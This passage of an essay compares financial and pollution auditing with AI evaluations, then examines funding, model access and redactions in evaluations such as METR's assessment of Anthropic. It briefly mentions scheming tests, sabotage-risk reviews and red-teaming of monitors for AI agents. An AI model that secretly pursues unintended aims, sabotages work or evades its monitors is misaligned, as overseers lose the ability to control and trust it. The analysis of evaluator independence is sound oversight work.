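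Finally, researchers seldom observe audit quality directly. A company restates its accounts only if somebody discovers a misstatement, so an audit that missed one nobody ever found counts as good. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, checked several common measures against the PCAOB's confidential findings on individual audits. Several predicted deficient audits, but audits that ended in a going-concern warning, supposedly a sign of quality, had more deficiencies than others. An auditor may feel that the warning protects it and so do less work. This finding weakens the study by DeFond and colleagues, which treated the willingness to warn as a sign of independence.

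The research gives little support to the idea that consulting fees were the main cause of bad audits before 2002. It can't show that auditors are unaffected by who pays them, and it doesn't test the stronger claim that they are psychologically incapable of impartiality.

### Lawsuits and the loss of clients

DeFond and colleagues' explanation relies on auditors having something to fear. In 2001, before Enron collapsed, Andersen paid $7 million to settle SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management and agreed to pay $110 million to shareholders of Sunbeam, another client with misstated accounts. The two payments came to a little over 1% of a year's revenue, and the partners responsible for other clients may barely have noticed them.

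By contrast, Andersen lost hundreds of clients after it admitted in January 2002 that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice that June, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. As DeAngelo had predicted, the auditor lost clients once its failure was detected, but the threat of losing them hadn't prevented the failure.

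Investors may have valued Andersen's other clients less as well. Chaney and Philipich (2002) found that those companies' shares fell by about 2% in the three days after the admission, as would be expected if investors had begun to doubt their accounts. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) replied that other market news at the time could explain the fall.

The collapse also made such a punishment harder to repeat. It left four firms large enough to audit the biggest multinationals, and many companies can't choose freely among them, because a firm can't audit a company to which it has sold certain services. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports a June 2026 speech in which the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, described a company whose directors said they had no choice of auditor. Clients with no other eligible auditor can't leave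 after a scandal, and a regulator will hesitate to close a firm if that would leave only three of that size.

### What public inspection adds

Inspection makes a poor audit more likely to be detected even if the company doesn't collapse. PCAOB inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and check whether it gathered enough evidence for its opinions. The board publishes part of what they find. It inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer.

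The effect of PCAOB inspections is hard to measure inside the United States because every auditor of a listed company is subject to them. Auditors of foreign companies with US listings offer a comparison, since they are supposed to be inspected too, but some governments have refused to let the inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to issue going-concern warnings and to report serious weaknesses in a client's internal controls. The two groups of auditors hadn't differed in these respects before the PCAOB existed, so a permanent difference between the countries doesn't explain the gap. Local regulation doesn't explain it either, because the effect appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

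Aobdia's finding is a reason to be cautious about the warnings, but it doesn't apply in the same way to the reports of weak controls. There is also evidence from other measures that inspection improves audits. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that had no US listing but used an auditor that the PCAOB oversees. The companies' audits improved after the auditor's first inspection. Inspectors had no interest in these clients, so the auditors had apparently changed how they worked in general.

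Fung and colleagues found that actual inspections improved audits more than the threat of inspection did. *Audit Regulation and Debt Financing*, which looks at how companies borrow, found that the threat mattered more. Lenders may react as soon as inspection becomes possible, whereas auditors may have to see their deficiencies before they can correct them.

Outsiders seem to trust inspected auditors more. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) found that when an auditor received a report without deficiencies, its clients raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. *Audit regulation and cost of equity capital* (2020) links access for inspectors to more accurate analysts' forecasts and a lower cost of capital, with a smaller reduction for companies that were already well governed. These results measure confidence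 in the accounts, which can be misplaced, but together with the changes in auditors' own reports they make a fairly strong case that inspection works.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 when its auditor, EY, could not confirm that €1.9 billion of its cash existed. The money was supposed to be in trust accounts in the Philippines. EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for about ten years, and the Financial Times had been publishing doubts about them for several years.

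Most of the restraints on the auditor were in place. EY was one of the world's four largest accounting firms and had thousands of other clients to lose. Germany had a public body that inspected auditors, and European rules limited the consulting auditors could sell to listed clients. Lawsuits were a weaker threat than in the United States, because German law capped an auditor's liability for negligence at €4 million for the audit of a listed company.

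Andersen knew what was wrong with Enron's accounting, but EY seems not to have discovered that Wirecard's cash was missing. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY did not ask the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money to confirm the balances, and relied instead on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. A ban on consulting would not have corrected that omission. The fee may still have contributed, since an auditor anxious not to annoy a client may accept weak documents. But the size of Wirecard's fees would not have distinguished it in advance from EY's other clients.

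In 2023 the German regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and certain others. The ban was the heavier penalty for a firm of EY's size because it cost EY future fees.

### Changing the auditor

If familiarity makes auditors lenient, one remedy is to force companies to change auditors. US law requires audit firms to replace the lead partner after five years but lets the firm stay indefinitely. The European Union generally requires a new firm after ten years, though countries may allow extensions. A firm that must leave has less future income from the client to protect, and it knows its successor will look at its work.

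The drawback of rotation is that a new auditor knows less about the company. EY has audited Coca-Cola for about 100 years, and Logothetis, who was the partner in charge before he moved to the PCAOB, argues that the firm knows where to look because of this history. He says the place to look at Coca-Cola is the tax provision, because the company operates all over the world, and that an inspector who checked its inventory would learn nothing useful. In DeAngelo's terms, rotation may make an auditor more likely to report a misstatement but less likely to find one.

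Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent reporting was more common in an auditor's first three years with a client, and no more common after a long relationship. Companies with something to hide may change auditors for that reason, so the finding may not show that long tenure prevents fraud. Singer and Zhang (2018) found that the longer an auditor had served, the later misstatements came to light.

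Compulsory rotation avoids some of this selection, because companies change auditors on a fixed schedule rather than when it suits them. Italy has required a change every nine years since the 1970s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of reported earnings there was lower in the first three years after a change than later. Spain passed a similar rule in 1988 but dropped it in 1995, before auditors reached the limit. Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera (2009) found that Spanish auditors were no more willing to issue going-concern warnings while the rule was in force.

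On this evidence, compulsory rotation has a visible drawback in the early years and no clearly demonstrated benefit to independence. It also leaves the main incentive in place, because the client still pays the new auditor, who wants to keep the client until the next rotation.

### US audit oversight in 2026

The PCAOB's main public measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. In August 2026 it published results for the six largest firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) compares these with earlier years.

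| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte. The inspectors also choose mostly risky audits, so the deficiency rates may be higher than for audits in general. But firms try to guess which files the inspectors will want and, according to Logothetis, "send an army of people" to review those files first. If so, the inspected audits may be better than others of similar difficulty.

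George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that the four largest firms improved so much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he puts the odds of their combined deficiency rate falling from 20% to 8% by chance at 1 in 14,000. If the trend of earlier years had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. Over the same period, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Kramer also notes that the board dated its reports on Deloitte and KPMG May 21, but its report on EY, which improved the most, July 22. He suspects that the board removed some of the inspectors' findings after firms objected, but admits that this is speculation.

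Kramer's suspicion matters more because the people who would have decided, Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant, all used to work at EY. Kramer asks for confirmation that they took no part in decisions about the firm. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

A rate of 8% is less startling over a longer period. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reports that the four firms' combined rate was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021, and 26% in 2022 and 2023. Auditors probably didn't become twice as careless in two years, so the rate may partly depend on how strict the inspectors are.

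Results for other firms don't settle the matter either. The PCAOB examined parts of 780 audits in 2025 and found deficiencies in 23%, down from 38% the year before (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). US firms outside the global networks also improved sharply, which favouritism towards the four largest firms wouldn't explain. Greater leniency towards all firms could explain it, but then the deficiency rate for foreign firms in the global networks should have fallen, and it rose slightly, from 24% to 26%. Logothetis says that the PCAOB is still working out the causes.

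Punishment has become lighter. *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's fines fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, and that the board concluded most of that year's cases before its previous chair was forced out in July. In August 2026 the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Its plan for 2026 to 2030 would aim enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Under that plan, an auditor who overlooks a misstatement that happens to do no harm would have less to fear.

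Some companies may also need less auditing. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) explains that in May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt many more companies from having an auditor check their internal controls. Accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees if the SEC eases the rules introduced after Enron (Umesh, 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*). In this case, auditors have a financial interest in more checking.

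The largest change may be in what inspectors examine. The PCAOB is considering shifting some effort from individual audits to grading each firm's system of quality control, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council*. Logothetis compares this with aviation regulators, who check an airline's maintenance records instead of inspecting single flights. Andersen's failure at Enron supports inspecting the system, since a better one would have stopped one partner from overruling the firm's experts.

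The standard that would underpin this approach takes effect on December 15, 2026, a year late. *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (Lynn, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the SEC's chairman had sought the delay after hearing from audit firms. In September the PCAOB voted to drop the standard's requirement for an external quality-control function, subject to the SEC's approval. Inspectors would then rely more on firms' own systems, which would have less outside scrutiny built into them. If inspectors also examined fewer individual audits, it would be harder to tell whether a good system was producing accurate audits.

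## What happened when auditors were assigned at random and paid from a common fund

Unlike the studies of company audits, the Gujarat experiment compared auditors hired by the client with auditors the client neither chose nor paid. Pollution readings are also easier to check than company accounts, because someone else can measure the same chimney again.

### Audits priced below their cost

Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Farmers had sued the state government for letting industrial waste into an irrigation canal, and the High Court ordered the audits in response, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the experiment. An auditor was supposed to visit each plant in three seasons a year, sample its air and waste water, and send the readings to the state's pollution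 regulator.

Each plant chose its auditor and paid about $480 on average. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. But an honest audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type of plant in the experiment, cost about $800. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often didn't take all the samples.

As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use, so it gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

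### Four changes for half of the plants

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. A lottery left 240 of them under the old rules and put 233 under new ones, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of $900 from a central pool, which covered the cost of an honest audit and a small profit.
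- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The auditors knew that these backchecks could happen but not when.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the last quarter $700, so the average stayed at $900.

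Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise backchecks at some plants still audited under the old rules. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, but only 41% did so in the backchecks. So out of every 100 plants, auditors passed 93, and at least 52 of those, more than half, were over the limit.

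Auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit far more than the backchecks did.

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

The backchecks showed no such cluster. They would have shown one if plants were cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, or if the government had chosen a limit that most plants could barely meet. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one slightly below the limit, because the plant passes and the figure isn't suspiciously low.

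The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. The invented readings therefore hid good performance as well as bad.

Across all air and water pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance for about 85% of readings, while the backchecks found compliance for 56%. About 29% of readings therefore falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. They also removed about 70% of the average bias, which had been 0.30 standard deviations. The remaining cluster of particulate readings suggests that some false reporting continued.

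### The same firms under both sets of rules

Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. The difference was 15 points across all firms. This suggests that the new rules didn't produce better reports only by attracting more honest auditors.

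The firms evidently responded to the rules that applied at each plant. If honesty were simply a trait of the firm, its reports should have been equally honest at both kinds of plant. The higher fees can't have worked just by making firms richer, because a firm could have spent the extra money on careful work at any plant. A firm with several teams might have sent its most careful people where the colleges were likely to check, but that would also be a response to incentives.

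This comparison uses only the auditors' own readings. When the researchers compared each firm's readings with backchecks, they had far fewer observations, and the estimated improvement of 0.15 standard deviations could have been due to chance (p = 0.12).

The result is compatible with the experiments on motivated judgement. An auditor who writes down a reading she never took knows she made it up, so fear of a backcheck can stop her. An expert who sincerely misreads ambiguous evidence may not respond the same way.

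### Why the dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The way the regulator responded to violations explains this pattern. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities less than 10% of the time when it found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when the reading was above ten times the limit. An honest audit was therefore a serious threat only to plants far over the limit. If the regulator had never punished anyone, more accurate reports might not have reduced pollution at all.

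The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because it depends partly on very high readings at a few plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 0.5% of readings, the effect fell to 0.14 standard deviations, and capping the top 1% reduced it to 0.11. They believe the high readings were genuine, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

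Plants could also avoid a bad report by not submitting one. In a typical year, about 30% of plants under each set of rules submitted nothing, although the official penalty was closure. Some of these plants had closed or didn't think the requirement applied to them, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants under the old rules deliberately didn't submit reports.

### Which of the four changes mattered

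The experiment introduced its changes as a package, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. There are some clues about their individual effects, but none comes from randomly assigning the changes separately.

Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have worked. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about $520 more than inventing the readings, but the new fee was only $420 above the old price. On average, an auditor would have made more money by taking the higher fee and still inventing readings.

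The bonus for accuracy probably helped. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. No such jump occurred under the old rules, which makes it less likely that some other change at that time was the cause. But the bonus can't explain the whole improvement, because the two groups' reports already differed in the first season.

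Backchecks may help even when the plant still chooses and pays the auditor. After the colleges made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, the firms that audited the visited plants began to report more accurately at plants under those rules. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but think the firms realised that someone might now check their work at these plants too.

### Italy's lottery for municipal auditors

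A reform in Italy comes closer to changing only who appoints the auditor. Every Italian municipality must have its budget reviewed by outside auditors, who also advise it on matters such as tax collection. Mayors used to control the choice of auditor. A 2011 law replaced that choice with a random draw but left the auditors' duties and the rules on their pay unchanged.

Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared municipalities that had switched to randomly assigned auditors with those that had not yet switched. This was possible because each municipality switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015. After the switch, municipalities spent 9% more on repaying debt and had budget surpluses that were 8% larger. They collected over 20% more property tax, apparently by taxing property that had previously escaped tax rather than by raising rates,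 and they didn't cut spending.

Municipalities that had not yet switched also improved if they were near one that had, by about 60% as much. The simple comparison may therefore understate the reform's effect.

Nobody repeated the auditors' work as the colleges did in Gujarat, so better finances are only indirect evidence of more accurate audits. The draw also changed several things at once. The share of auditors who won a second term fell from 57% to 1%, so an auditor could no longer expect another contract as a reward. The share who lived in the municipality they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%.

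Both changes seem to have mattered. The improvement was larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for a second. It came mainly from municipalities whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. In small municipalities, most of the improvement came from auditors who had never done this work before, but large municipalities, which had to use experienced auditors, also improved.

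Compulsory rotation of company auditors may have shown so little benefit because the company still chooses the next auditor. In Italy, by contrast, neither the old auditor nor the new one could gain another term by pleasing the mayor.

Random assignment, like rotation, may leave auditors knowing less about their clients. In the revised summary of her study, Vannutelli reports that the reform worked better when auditors had more expertise, and suggests there may be a trade-off between bias and information.

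### What lasted and what spread

Italy partly reversed its reform in December 2019, when large municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee. Gujarat kept its new way of assigning auditors but left out the backchecks.

The Gujarat regulator approved the new system in 2012 and introduced it in 2015, after the High Court agreed. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, the experimenters' research network. 3ie says the 2015 guidelines also called for checks on the auditors' work, but by 2019 the regulator had not begun on-site backchecks and only examined the written reports. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had first adopted the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suspects that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence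 of existing auditors, delayed the rest.

Examining a report on paper is a poor substitute for a backcheck, because an invented reading can look normal. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports any measurement of the audits' accuracy since 2015. The experiment shows that the full package worked, but it doesn't show that the cheaper version does.

Officials in two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied Gujarat's system but didn't adopt it. Neither state had outside auditors to reassign, and as of 2019 their factories only had to certify their own compliance.

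In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the national Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment of auditors but leave their fees to later guidelines. The auditors' tasks under the rules also include audits assigned by a project's owner, so owners may still have some say in who audits them. Policy Circle's commentary *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India also needs pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators.

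According to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026), the environment minister said in June 2026 that the audits were now mandatory. But the body that will certify auditors was appointed only that March, and the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* still lists the application forms as available "soon".

### What a common fund needs

When a fund assigns auditors and pays them a flat fee, an auditor no longer loses business by reporting bad news. She can still save money by skipping the work, and the plant can still offer her a bribe. An auditor who cared only about money would therefore report honestly when

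cost of doing the work + bribe < chance of being caught × loss if caught

In Gujarat, doing the audit work cost about $520, so an auditor could save that much by skipping it. If the chance of being caught was 20%, the auditor would have had to lose more than $2,600 when caught for skipping the work to be unprofitable, even if the plant offered no bribe. An honest audit of a textile plant earned a profit of only about $100, so this loss would have equaled the profit from more than 26 such audits.

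The bonus for accuracy wouldn't have been enough by itself to make honest work worthwhile financially. On average, the best-paid auditors earned $350 more per audit than the worst-paid, less than the $520 they could save by inventing readings, though honest work cost less at some plants. But auditors probably also feared losing their licences, and with them all their audit work.

The fee therefore has to exceed the cost of an honest audit. If it only covers that cost, an auditor loses nothing when the fund stops hiring her. A higher fee gives her more to lose, but it deters cheating only if someone is likely to catch her.

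The fund also needs someone with no stake in the verdicts to assign evaluators, and enough qualified evaluators to choose from. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment could use. Italy draws three names for each post. About a fifth of those drawn first refuse, but fewer than 3% of municipalities have needed a second draw. Some people have proposed a fund for AI evaluators, which would have fewer qualified candidates. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an evaluator needs a long time to learn about a client.

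An auditor's work is easiest to check when someone can repeat the measurement. Even then, one mismatch proves little because a plant's pollution changes from day to day, so the bonus in Gujarat depended on an average over several pollutants. The people who do the backchecks must also stay independent, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period they might begin to collude with the auditors. If nobody can repeat the work, a fund can still end the client's power to replace an evaluator, as the Italian draw did, but whoever runs it will have trouble telling whether the work was careful.

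## Who pays for AI evaluations and what else developers control

In Gujarat, the regulator could send someone to any factory to measure its smoke again. But outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only with the developer's permission, because the model runs only on computers the developer controls. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may therefore still depend on it for access to the model.

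### What evaluators test and what they need

A capability benchmark is a set of tasks, such as mathematics problems, that measures how much a model can do. Developers run benchmarks on their own models, and outside groups such as Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, run them on developers' models too. Tests for dangerous abilities check whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Developers also run these tests, as do the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a non-profit that studies whether companies might lose control of their AI systems.

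Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do, which may differ from what it can do. Apollo Research, for example, tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Reviews of safety practices examine the company as well as the model. A reviewer may judge whether the company's evidence supports its claims about risk, or attack its safeguards to test them. METR's *Updates* lists work of both kinds, including three weeks that a staff member spent looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

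| Kind of evaluation | What an outside evaluator typically needs from the developer |
|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | Ordinary use of the model, often after release |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Use of the model before release, sometimes in a version with fewer safeguards |
| Test of behaviour | Use of the model, and sometimes its written reasoning |
| Review of safety practices | Internal documents, data and interviews with staff |

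Outsiders can do some evaluations without the developer's help. Anyone can test a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model uses to compute its output. Some groups also rate companies' safety practices using only public information. But a reviewer who wants to know what a company left out of its public reports needs the company's help.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes evaluators who produce new facts from those who analyse existing evidence. He suspects that when AI is most dangerous, outsiders should produce only a fairly small share of the facts that matter to a risk analysis, with companies reporting the rest. A reviewer would then depend mostly on information from the company under review, like an auditor who has to work mostly from the client's own records.

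Outside evaluators also differ in how much they check a developer's claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes some who confirm a developer's work, for instance by repeating a test in which a model fell just short of a danger threshold. Others use their own methods. Still others design tests for the developer's internal use because the company lacks expertise in a field such as biology. These evaluators are more like suppliers than auditors. The forum calls all of this third-party assessment, so readers can't tell from the label whether anyone challenged the developer's claims.

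### What 75 system cards reveal

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, the broadest study of who does this work, identifies who carried out each of the 519 evaluations in the 75 system cards and who funded the evaluator. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves, leaving about 166, or roughly two per system card, to others. The same outside bodies, including some that developers helped to fund, appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards.

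The outside evaluators' funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than expected by chance. Evaluators who share a donor may also share that donor's view of which risks deserve attention, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

The mapping depends on what evaluators and funders disclose. An evaluator that keeps a developer's payment private looks independent, so there are probably more financial ties than the mapping shows. The mapping also misses any test that a developer commissioned but left out of its system card. Confidentiality about such ties is normal in this field. METR (2026) describes a policy that sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. The policy covers relationships with AI companies, funding and access to models.

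The 68% figure also counts every evaluation equally, whether it was a quick benchmark or a study that took several weeks, so it doesn't measure how much outsiders influenced any decision to release a model.

### Fees, credits, access and careers

An evaluator that charges a developer for a test has the same problem as a rating agency, because it may lose the next contract if its verdict is harsh. Payment in kind is harder to classify. Testing a model requires running it many times, and developers often let evaluators do this for free. MATS, a research training programme that is not an evaluator, received free access to ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool in 2026, which MATS's *Financial Transparency* values at $120,000.

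*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) treats a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. It treats free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the developer can stop providing them. An evaluator with enough money could then buy access at the usual price, at least for a model already on sale.

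Only the developer can provide early access to a model, and this access has no usual price. An evaluator that loses it must wait until the model is on sale, which is too late to influence the release. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access had at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers count the ability to run and continue tests as part of independence.

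Governments can have the same difficulty. Kenya's AI safety institute wrote tasks and translated data for a 2025 international test of AI agents, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led it, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models.

Evaluators and developers may also share backers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports both METR and Epoch AI, and its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. An investor gains when the company does well, but Tallinn has also warned for years about the dangers of AI. If his money influences evaluators, the direction of the bias isn't obvious, so readers can't correct for it.

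Careers also tie evaluators to developers. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, explained that METR has to compete with AI developers for staff. An evaluator's employee who hopes to join a developer has a personal reason not to annoy it, even if her employer has none. Optimism as well as accuracy helped stock analysts' careers, and the same could be true for AI evaluators.

A developer may insist on reviewing a report before publication and removing confidential material. This can change what readers learn even when the evaluator's judgement is sound.

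### The terms evaluators publish

METR runs on donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. Its donors include the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office. It does use large amounts of free model access from AI companies. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably afford to pay for much of this access. Its policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

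Epoch AI takes money from AI developers. Its *Funders* lists paid or collaborative work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including developing FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, for OpenAI. When Epoch chooses partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access agreements, though its list may omit engagements worth less than $30,000.

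Donations are Epoch's main source of money. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has given about $47.8 million since 2022, roughly 96% of the total from donations for which Epoch lists an amount. This includes $22.7 million given in October 2026. Losing that support would hurt Epoch far more than losing a typical contract. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a stake in the industry's success, though the shares are part of a diversified portfolio.

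Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) presents a conflict-of-interest policy together with rules for security and publishing. Apollo wants AI evaluation to follow the example of larger, established industries. One such industry is company auditing, where the client chooses and pays the evaluator. Apollo's reporting of its tests for scheming compares well with other work in the field. Buck Shlegeris counts these tests among the evaluations whose conclusions don't rely on evidence hidden from readers.

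The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't need developers' fees. Its budget is about $80 million a year, judging by a comparison with its US counterpart in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). When the institute or METR tests for dangerous abilities, some of the secrecy protects the evaluator's own material, according to Shlegeris's classification. There is good reason to keep test questions secret, since published ones could end up in a model's training data and spoil the test, and some could help an attacker. But readers then have to trust the evaluator, just as they must trust a company that withholds its data.

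### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

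According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also did its own research inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

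METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. An index that combines many benchmarks gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

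METR's estimate covers faster progress from every cause, while the August report described how much AI was speeding up research, so the two don't directly contradict each other. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. The disagreement is clearer in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

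METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. As a result, readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR could freely share its main conclusions, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

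Those rights made the redactions less harmful. Readers who know that most of the best evidence is missing can rely on the report less, whereas they might otherwise take the remaining evidence for the whole case. Similarly, investors can correct for rating shopping if borrowers must disclose every rating they asked for.

But readers can't tell from the report how another expert would have interpreted the missing evidence. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Such ambiguity makes motivated judgement easier, and the usual protection is to have rival experts examine the same material, which the redactions prevented. The redactions may also have made the public evidence look weaker than the full evidence, since Anthropic had most reason to hide whatever was speeding up its research.

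Earlier redactions mattered less. In a March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, METR (2026) listed five redactions and judged that revealing the material would have done the company some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The November assessment concerned the speed of research, where the most important evidence for judging the risk is also among a company's most valuable secrets.

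### Why refusing cash leaves a conflict

A rating agency that gives an honest but unwelcome verdict puts future fees at risk. An evaluator that refuses fees still has something to lose:

expected loss from a harsh verdict = value of continued access × chance that the developer ends it

An evaluator such as METR needs access from developers for much of its work, and donors presumably support it partly because it can see things that others can't. Adan and colleagues describe the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on the industry's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger their access, even if nobody censors them. An evaluator in this position might soften a verdict even if no developer threatens it.

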